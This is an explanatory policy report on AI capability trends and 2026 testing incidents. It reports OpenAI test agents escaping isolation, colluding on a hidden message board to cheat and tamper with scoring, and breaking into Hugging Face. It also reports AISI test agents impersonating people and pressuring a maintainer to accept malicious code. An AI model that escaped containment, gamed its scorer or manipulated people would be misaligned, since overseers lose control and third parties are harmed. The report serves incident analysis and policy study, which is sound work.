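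A good fit to the past doesn't guarantee that a trend will continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January figures, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, when one of the training methods behind it would be using a sizeable share of developers' computing power. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also about tenfold a year, so METR's measurements showed no slowdown by November. AISI described its own curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

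### What the number leaves out

#### Clean tasks

Computers must be able to score most of these tasks, so each has clear instructions and a definite right answer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that ordinary work is messier and that models do worse on messier tasks. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee who doesn't know the project. An experienced colleague might do it much faster.

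Horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. A main author on METR's original paper wrote in a note METR published in January (METR, 2026) that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

METR's November update includes some tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new AI tests, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own office work that month. None met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

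Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a broader criticism, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He found that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work with the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from his use of another index of AI ability to extend METR's results, but the gap is too large to ignore. He also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

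Naam's findings are about research work inside AI companies, so they don't show how closely AISI's hacking exercises match real attacks. Nobody has published a similar comparison for the hacking exercises, but they do leave out defenders, as AISI's cyber ranges did.

#### Few long tasks

AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. When a model passes every long task, AISI can't tell from the data where its success rate would fall to 80%, and almost any horizon above a certain length fits. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allowed on the cyber ranges. Without the limit, models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

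The minister's figure probably understates progress because of the token limit. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a higher limit would probably have shown faster growth as well as longer horizons.

METR had the same problem. Its January set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had been timed on only five of them. In May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. In June METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to the model's ability, though it judged that the model was roughly on trend.

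The margins of error are wide even for models well within the range. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Adding more long tasks narrowed the interval to between about 3 and 12 hours. Intervals this wide can't be used to rank two models whose horizons differ by 20%.

#### Success half the time

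METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks roughly two hours long, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon of two hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can be trusted with two-hour tasks, or that it has an even chance of completing each one.

That pattern matters for security, because an attacker gains nothing by retrying tasks that the model fails every time. A government department handing work to a model needs to know in advance which tasks it will fail. A METR author noted that some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, more than METR's set contained in January.

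### The slope and the level

METR's author is much more confident in the long-run growth rate than in any single model's horizon. If METR has overestimated every task's length by a factor of two, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time does not change.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found the same pattern after allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including their failed attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The minister gave Parliament a doubling time and no horizon, so he used the more robust of the two figures.

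However, an error that grows with task length would change the slope, and the longest tasks have the fewest human timings. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one such error, which would arise if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

A doubling may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon falls within that easier range. If AISI's cyber tasks have a similar range, some of the growth AISI measured required less improvement than the doubling time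 suggests.

### How the measure changed in the retelling

The hours in a time horizon are the time a human expert would need for a task. The most common misreading is that they are how long a model can work unattended. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, for example, described AISI's benchmarks as estimating "how long AI systems can complete cybersecurity tasks autonomously". METR reports that models are usually several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete. If a rule based on this misreading required a person to check on a model with an eight-hour horizon every eight hours, then by the first check the model could have finished several tasks that would each take an expert eight hours.

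The minister's statement made this misreading easier. The minister described models completing long tasks "with little or no human intervention", then gave the AISI figure in the next sentence without explaining whose time AISI was counting. Clear examples of legislators repeating the mistake are hard to find.

ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* credited the 4.7-month doubling to the newer models, which had outperformed that trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that "cyber capabilities were doubling", whereas AISI had found that the length of tasks was doubling. Capability has no natural unit, so it is unclear what doubling it would mean. AISI had been similarly loose in its earlier trends report, where it wrote that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months".

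Faisal's headline about a week's worth of human work left out the success rate. A more careful version of the minister's sentence would be: "On short hacking exercises with no defenders, the length of tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take, doubled about every five months from late 2024 to February 2026."

### Planning for models that don't exist yet

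Despite these problems, governments have good reason to use trends, because making policy takes longer than a generation of models lasts. The minister's statement mentioned a cyber security bill and £90 million of spending over three years. If horizons doubled every five months, they would grow about 147-fold in those three years, and if they doubled every eight months, about 23-fold. Officials shouldn't rely on either number. But designing the programme around today's models would assume that growth will stop, which has less evidence behind it than either doubling time.

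Extrapolations have so far tended to be too low, at least on the benchmarks. METR's author noted that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, while a seven-month doubling time would have predicted growth of about 2.4 times. AISI almost halved its eight-month estimate of the doubling time after only three months. The Decoder reports that Lyptus, which timed ten security professionals, also found rapid growth in hacking ability, with an estimated doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

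Trends are much less useful for predicting when a particular danger will arrive. AISI wrote that its evidence can't show when models will reach a given capability threshold or how they would perform against defended systems. METR's author noted that in one prominent forecasting model, changing one assumption about how growth speeds up moves the predicted arrival of fully automated programming from 2028 to 2050.

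A government can plan around the trend's growth rate without believing any date it predicts. If horizons double every five months, they grow fivefold between annual revisions of official guidance, which is a good argument for revising it more often. A law timed to take effect when the trend line was due to cross some level would depend on the predicted date, the part of the forecast that the data support least. It would be safer to tie the law to a test result and use the trend to decide how soon the test needs to be ready.

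## Tests that caused real incidents in summer 2026

In September, the minister for AI told Parliament that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions in several tests over the summer, and that some had reached real computer systems and real people. These incidents were the main subject of his statement, which included only one sentence on AISI's doubling figure. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Later that month, agents in one of AISI's tests tried to trick strangers into accepting malicious code.

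### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 very difficult hacking tasks. The company meant each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents used flaws in the company's internal software to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

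METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three investigators, reports that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

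The agents influenced one another, so what the 700 did was closer to one event than to 700 separate ones. The figures therefore don't mean that an agent has a 58% chance of attacking someone. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Some other agents read the message board and refused to take part.

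METR and Redwood found that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it. Some agents looked for answers to the test, which early accounts had given as the reason for the attack. Most agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they had read about ExploitGym online and reasoned that the scorer would reject an answer obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the break-in could not have raised these agents' scores.

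The investigators inferred these motives from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect what actually drove them, but the pattern of tasks broadly supports their account. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Even without knowing the agents' motives, testers can respond to this finding by checking that every task has a solution and rewarding models for stopping when they can't find it.

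The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. One of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, then repaired the service and restarted the tests. The people handling that incident didn't know about the message board. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI's own alarm did not go off until 19 July. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

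### AISI's accident

Less than a week after OpenAI's announcement, AISI also had an accident. It was comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them 122 times in total. The developers' filters against hacking were off, and AISI had left internet access on because a human attacker would have it.

In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people and organisations outside the task. In the worst sequence, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no real-world harm from the actions, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were careful.

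AISI published enough detail to work out a rate for each model, with help from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026):

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0–8% |

The true uncertainty is larger, because the intervals assume independent runs, but one agent left behind accounts and files that later agents found and used. AISI had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the agent believed that it couldn't solve the task without going outside it. That doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents with the correct instructions also went outside the task.

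Another possible excuse is that the model thought everyone it was dealing with was simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by recreating the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. A developer that dismisses bad behaviour whenever a model mentions a simulation would therefore miss some real failures.

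AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, describes three changes: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how AISI designs tests and the systems they run on. With these in place, AISI resumed most of its testing about nine weeks after the accident.

Other testers had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and paused outside cyber testing of its unreleased models for several weeks, according to Reuters. Another firm had evidently not learned from the summer's incidents by October, when agents in its test probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. The agents got no private data.

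### Accidents as evidence

OpenAI and AISI weren't trying to produce the behaviour they reported, unlike Anthropic's researchers in the blackmail scenario. The accidents also tested defences that a staged demonstration leaves out, including OpenAI's alarms and a volunteer's judgement about suspicious code.

The setting was still unusual, because the agents faced extremely hard tasks without the protections that ordinary customers' agents have. OpenAI later found that its public ChatGPT setup could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Even that may not be enough for a product with so many users. For example, if 10% of unprotected runs led to an attack, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.1%, or 1,000 attacks in a million equally difficult runs.

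Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked the hundredfold figure. METR and Redwood's agreement with the company covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded how well safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended and how good OpenAI's own investigation was. The investigators took no payment and read about 1,300 transcripts, but they had only six days at OpenAI's offices, according to beSpacific's 2026 repost of the report's opening.

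Critics thought this was too little. In a LessWrong comment on *Brief independent investigation*, a reader blamed OpenAI for restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that US air-crash investigators get, by law if necessary. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, another forum post, complained that OpenAI's technical report included almost none of the models' own reasoning and treated the problem as more ordinary than it was. OpenAI's shorter summary does quote some of that reasoning, including passages that make the agents look bad.

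These limits affect the explanation of the break-in more than the evidence that it happened. Hugging Face had detected and announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. GitHub, where the fake accounts appeared, partly supported AISI's account by confirming that the agents had broken its rules. Few demonstrations have a victim who can confirm part of what happened.

The public also learns about only some accidents. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. Officials therefore can't estimate how common such incidents are by counting the ones in the news. The difference doesn't prove concealment, because many of the other incidents may have been minor.

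### What governments took the incidents to show

#### Britain in September and October

In his statement to Parliament on 7 September, the minister, Narayan, treated the incidents mainly as a failure of security. He said that capable models had been running without strong enough controls, and that existing best practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He also listed the unusual conditions, including reduced safeguards and impossible tasks, and named AISI alongside OpenAI and Anthropic.

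"Almost certainly" is stronger than the public evidence supports. OpenAI had tested the isolation of its virtual computers, and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. The case for monitoring is better. OpenAI says the monitoring system it used in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had studied the attack by then, so this doesn't show that the system would catch a different attack.

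Narayan also said that the affected organisations had all met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions. If he was right on both points, those standards demand less than best practice, which is an argument for raising them. He promised to consider stronger protections for autonomous AI and mentioned £115 million for two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a government team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Much of the rest of his list was about cyber-attacks in general.

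The announcement of 12 October dealt more directly with what had happened in July. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) said the government would look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. It would also explore changing its cyber security bill to cover "loss of control", in which AI systems evade human oversight. The legal changes were still only under consideration, and the government had to work out the details with Parliament. The government would also use AI to find weaknesses in its own systems, a more immediate measure that would not have stopped either accident. This built on pilots that had helped to identify and fix over 1,000 possible flaws.

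Narayan told AI companies that day, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." OpenAI could have followed that rule and still attacked Hugging Face, because it never planned to release the main model involved. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published the same day, recognises that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. AISI offered to help write standards for that stage but said it wasn't seeking to make them compulsory.

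#### The United States

The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Work on it had probably begun before the break-in, even though the timing made it look like a response. President Trump had already invited developers in June to submit models for testing.

State officials put more direct pressure on OpenAI. In August, 15 attorneys general asked the company for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. California went furthest and sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance, in this case by endangering the public. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked the court to order changes, impose penalties of $2,500 per violation and make OpenAI give up any profits from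 the practices.

Bonta argues that the break-in shows OpenAI misled people about its safety. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes him calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own report partly supports him, since staff had seen agents break out of their restrictions weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives the same interpretation of the report. Further escapes were therefore foreseeable, but it is less clear whether OpenAI could have foreseen an attack on another company. The break-in alone also can't settle whether OpenAI deceived people, which requires comparing the company's promises with what its managers knew.

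An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that followed the incident and to stronger safeguards. AISI found similar behaviour in other companies' models, which supports his first point but doesn't answer the complaint that OpenAI missed its own warning signs.

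### Trust in the testers

AISI's accident damages its credibility on containing AI agents much more than its credibility on measuring hacking ability. The accident showed, and AISI admitted, that it had not kept its precautions up to date as models improved. Companies could fairly ask why they should take its advice on containment. The misconfigured instructions are also a reason to check its measurements of hacking ability carefully. Its later configuration mistake, on Zero Energy, put no outsiders at risk because internet access was off by then.

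AISI published its report seven days after discovering the accident. OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in two days after its alarm, although Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public. AISI's first report was more useful to other testers because it gave the number of runs, described AISI's mistakes and listed what AISI would change. AISI also said it intended to have METR review the incident independently, which matters because an organisation investigating itself may be too forgiving.

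AISI published promptly and still received unflattering coverage. Willison wrote the next day, "It happened again." But if GitHub or the maintainer had broken the news instead, AISI would have had to explain its silence as well as the accident. Ministers also kept relying on AISI's work. The Prime Minister read from its letter in November, and the NCSC based advice on its tests in December. This shows continued confidence inside government, though not necessarily among the companies whose models AISI tests.

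### Did the warning shots lead to policy?

Some people who worry about AI hope for a "warning shot", an accident frightening enough to make governments act but too small to be a catastrophe. OpenAI used the term for the Hugging Face break-in. One of the METR and Redwood investigators called the break-in a major warning shot, and possibly the last, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

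The incidents clearly led the organisations responsible to make costly changes quickly. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It also began to require monitoring of the models' reasoning in tests like the one that went wrong. AISI and Anthropic also paused tests.

Governments did less. By early December, Britain was considering legal changes, the White House had a voluntary framework, and California was suing under existing law, but none of these had yet imposed a new legal duty on AI developers. Laws usually take longer than five months to pass, so it is too early to say the warning shots failed, and the British plans for near misses and runaway agents seem to be a response to them.

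The federal framework that followed the Hugging Face break-in was voluntary, even though the break-in had a victim. In June, the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from Fable 5 within a day of hearing about a jailbreak with no known victims. The size of the danger doesn't explain this difference. In June, officials had a particular product to restrict, a legal power they could use at once and a company they already distrusted. In July, the main model wasn't on sale, so officials had nothing to withdraw.

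People also disagreed about how to respond to the break-in. Narayan saw weak security, Bonta saw a company that had misled the public, and OpenAI saw a problem for the whole industry, and each could cite real evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal that would help narrow the disagreement by having companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Governments would learn more from the next accident if they agreed on the investigators' access beforehand, because in July OpenAI could still negotiate which questions METR and Redwood were allowed to ask.

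## The cryptographic weaknesses announced without details, December 2026

In December 2026 the US government urged organisations to act on discoveries that only a small group of people could examine. While testing unreleased AI models, Anthropic and OpenAI had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Banks, websites, phones and armies depend on cryptography to keep messages secret and prove who sent them. Neither the companies nor the government named the affected algorithms or said how serious the weaknesses were. After the July break-in, METR and Redwood Research could at least read transcripts of what OpenAI's agents had done.

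### The statements of 2 to 5 December

The government's remedy was post-quantum cryptography, which it already wanted as protection against quantum computers. A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, though nobody has built one. Post-quantum algorithms are designed to resist such a machine, as NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* explains. NIST, the US standards agency, has published post-quantum standards that rest on different mathematics, including ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

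The companies told the US government first, on a date they have not disclosed. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that on 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies issued a calmer joint statement. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, a cryptographer told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

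*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, told journalists the discovery was "new" and "valid". Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the NSA had been referring to their findings (Anthropic, 2026).

| Statement | What is affected | How urgent it is | What should happen |
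|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, 2 December | "some cryptographic systems currently in use" | "a significant threat" | Sensitive US networks should speed up their move at once |
| NSA and two other US agencies, 2 December | "some cryptography currently in use" | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" | Industry and government should upgrade quickly |
| NCSC, 3 December | Algorithms "currently in use" | "no immediate threat" | Organisations should keep to existing deadlines, with the highest-priority systems done by the end of 2030 |
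| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | Both companies will move their own systems by the first half of 2027 |

The three US agencies' wording does not rule out a threat that is immediate but not widespread. The NCSC ruled out any immediate threat, but Whitehouse also said that exploiting the discovery would remain "the domain of national security". That should reassure bank customers more than foreign ministries, whose main opponents are other countries' intelligence services.

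On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI also said that their findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but this doesn't mean that AI has found nothing against them. On 30 November, Anthropic had published separate research on a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and said it was now "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical, and the new standards are still the sensible choice.

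The companies' statement is also vague about what the models did. It credits researchers with finding the weaknesses while testing models, whereas *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) credits the models. Constantin is probably right, since the companies said they run these tests to learn what the models can do. But an official judging the models' abilities would want to know how much expert help they had.

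### How a threat can be serious but not immediate

Reuters could not immediately reconcile the NSA's "significant threat" with the joint statement's reassurance, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). Both can be true because, as the NSA warned, adversaries already collect encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. If a hospital needs to keep records secret for ten years and will take three years to replace its encryption, an attack that becomes practical at any time in the next 13 years could expose some of those records.

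Cryptographers also use "broken" differently from most people. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, explains that they call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet use the weakness against a real system. For example, the best publicly known attack on a typical 256-bit elliptic curve, a common basis for encryption and signatures, needs about 2^128 steps. Suppose an attacker has computers that can perform 10^18 steps a second:

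| Steps needed | Time to find one key |
|---|---|
| 2^128 (the expected strength) | About 11 trillion years |
| 2^100 (an invented weakness) | About 40,000 years |
| 2^80 (a worse invented weakness) | About two weeks |

A cryptographer would call the curve broken in both hypothetical cases. In the first, nobody's messages are in danger yet, but a further improvement to the attack could endanger them without much warning. In the second, a rich government could already read selected messages. The official statements fit the first case better, but they include no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the safety margin is left.

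### What people believed in the meantime

Experts tried to work out the missing details from the NSA's technical guidance. In it, the NSA told operators to look for several algorithms, including most elliptic curves other than two large ones, and suggested large versions of RSA, another widely used method, as a stopgap. Valsorda (2026), who maintains widely used cryptographic software, made an informed guess in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", while RSA might be safe for now. But Matishak and Martin pointed out that the guidance doesn't describe the listed algorithms as weakened, and that none of them had approval for national security systems anyway. The NSA may just have been listing what its existing rules exclude.

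Schneier later added that a reliable source had told him P-256, one of these curves, was broken in the cryptographers' sense. By contrast, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and told people to assume the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

These differences matter to an engineer who can't replace everything at once. Moving some systems from a 256-bit curve to RSA would gain time if Valsorda is right, but would waste effort if Prince's advice is right.

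Other claims went much further. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) described an "information vacuum" that people online had filled with fears that RSA was completely broken, or that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The forum post *NSA urges post-quantum cryptography ASAP* (orthonormal, 2026), published the day of the NSA's warning, called the warning fairly strong evidence that AI had shown that the mathematical problems behind RSA or elliptic curves have efficient solutions. The NSA had not announced this, and its suggestion of RSA as a stopgap counts against the claim about RSA.

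News outlets also went beyond the evidence. Paoletto's headline called the problem a "quantum encryption threat", though the NSA had described the discoveries as a threat in addition to quantum computing, and Whitehouse declined to say whether they involved quantum computers. Otto's article linked the warning to Anthropic's published research, which Whitehouse said was "not in the same ballpark" as the secret discovery. Johnson, writing for the same outlet four days later, treated the two findings as separate, but he took the companies' statement to suggest that their technology was not close to completely breaking any modern cryptography, when they had said only that there was no immediate threat to the public.

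*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin's price plunged during the week. Bitcoin uses elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, so investors had a reason to worry. The companies' statement didn't settle whether the weaknesses affect those curves. On the day they published it, Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon, The Rupture Brief reported. The price shows how frightened investors were, but it is poor evidence about the mathematics, since most investors relied on the same vague statements as everyone else.

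By 5 December a US official had told Caputo and colleagues that "bank accounts are not being drained" and that people didn't need to hoard food.

### What the companies could have published

The case for withholding the methods is strong, because a working method could help attackers at once, while defenders need years to replace the affected algorithms. Anthropic has also been willing to publish attacks that endanger nobody. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. Anthropic also published its November research, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the government.

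The case for withholding the algorithms' names is weaker. The names would have let defenders decide what to replace first, and by 3 December any attacker could read Valsorda's guess. Official confirmation would still have helped attackers somewhat, because they would have known that a search in that area was worth the money. It would also have justifiably frightened some people, perhaps including Bitcoin's owners. But fear was spreading anyway, including among people whose systems may not have been affected.

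The companies might also be able to prove that an attack works without revealing it. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post about the July findings, says that a full attack such as the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone can check whether it recovers secret keys. For an undisclosed attack, outside cryptographers could create new key pairs and challenge the companies to find the secret keys from the public ones. This would work only if the attack were practical, at least against a smaller version of the algorithm. If the attack makes breaking the algorithm slightly easier but still infeasible, somebody has to check the mathematics.

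The weaknesses may also not stay secret for long. The two companies found weaknesses separately, though they haven't said whether they found the same ones, and they acknowledged that American labs are not the only ones doing such research. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Schneier thought OpenAI's instruction to its researchers to stop cryptography work would help for only a few months, until open models caught up. AISI's estimate that open models lag by four to seven months is roughly consistent with this, but it is based on hacking rather than mathematics. If other researchers could soon make similar discoveries, the companies' mid-2027 deadline makes sense and Britain's 2030 deadline looks riskier.

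### Why the usual rules for software flaws fit badly

Security researchers normally handle a dangerous software flaw through coordinated disclosure. They tell the software's maker privately, give it time to prepare a fix (often about 90 days), and then publish the details so that others can check the work and learn from it. When Claude Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find flaws in Firefox, Mozilla could fix its own code and send all users an update.

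Anthropic and OpenAI followed the first step by telling the government privately. The post-quantum standards already provided a fix, but no single organisation can install it. NIST writes the standards, while thousands of companies build them into browsers, servers, phones, cars and industrial equipment, and two devices can use a new algorithm only if both support it. Signatures are especially slow to replace because, as Valsorda noted, an identity-checking system is secure only once it no longer trusts anything that depends on a vulnerable algorithm. An update also can't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded.

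Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update themselves will get the improvement without doing anything. Old equipment that nobody can update is a harder problem, and its owners may need years to deal with it.

Ninety days of secrecy would therefore be much too short, but waiting until everyone has switched might mean never publishing. The companies gave no date or condition for releasing the details. They also withheld the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell how long officials waited before warning anyone. A better arrangement would set a date for reviewing the secrecy and publish the names of the affected algorithms well before the methods.

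A long period of private notice also favours large companies. Cloudflare received a briefing, while a small firm had to decide whether to trust posts by Cloudflare's chief executive. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) acknowledged that people who knew the details had promised to keep them secret and would lose access to information if they spoke. He feared that panic would lead to a rushed, expensive upgrade that could itself take important systems offline.

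### What confirmation by a government agency is worth

Before the NCSC's confirmation, a sceptic could suspect that the companies had exaggerated or that the NSA was overreacting to Anthropic's published research. Whitehouse ruled out the overreaction and made exaggeration much less likely, since the NCSC has its own experts and had no product to promote. Officials offered no similar check in June, when they took Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak report that outsiders couldn't examine.

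The confirmation was less independent than it appears, though. Whitehouse said that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and he referred questions about who had made it to the NSA. He didn't say whether British mathematicians had reproduced the result or only reviewed what the Americans sent them. If they only reviewed it, they could have repeated a mistake in the American work.

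The word "valid" also doesn't indicate how large the weakness is. When researchers publish an attack, hundreds of specialists can look for errors, work out what resources it requires and test whether it applies to related algorithms. A small group of officials can check the central claim but can't replace all that work, and engineers need the results to decide what to fix first. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that, according to experts, there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. This reassurance was reasonable, but most experts could say only that they had seen no such evidence, because the important evidence was secret.

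There is also particular reason to distrust the NSA, because it breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting America's. Soghoian pointed out that leaked documents had shown it sneaking backdoors into standards, and that outsiders can't know whether it had already found these weaknesses and kept them for its own use. Its December advice is some evidence of good faith, since faster migration would make such weaknesses less useful to it. The guidance also allowed hybrid encryption, which combines an old algorithm with a new one so that an attacker must break both. An organisation that distrusts the NSA's view of the new standards can use a hybrid to keep whatever protection the old algorithm still provides.

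The secret evidence had to support only a modest change in policy. New equipment for US national security systems already had to be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027, and a June executive order had set deadlines for other federal systems. Telling people to carry out an existing plan faster is reasonable on the word of two governments and two companies. Soghoian reported that NIST is now preparing earlier dates for retiring the old standards. Those dates will impose costs on many organisations that have seen none of the evidence. NIST could first ask outside cryptographers to examine the findings in confidence and publish a short opinion on which algorithms are weaker and roughly how much time is left. The group that reviewed Anthropic's November research has already published an assessment of that work.

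## Legal duties to give governments test results

Amazon told officials about the Fable 5 jailbreak by phone, and Anthropic and OpenAI haven't disclosed when they told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses. When governments rely on such contacts, companies decide what officials learn and when. The European Union and California now legally require developers to report some of what they find, but the US federal government still depends on companies to volunteer information.

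### What each government requires

#### The European Union

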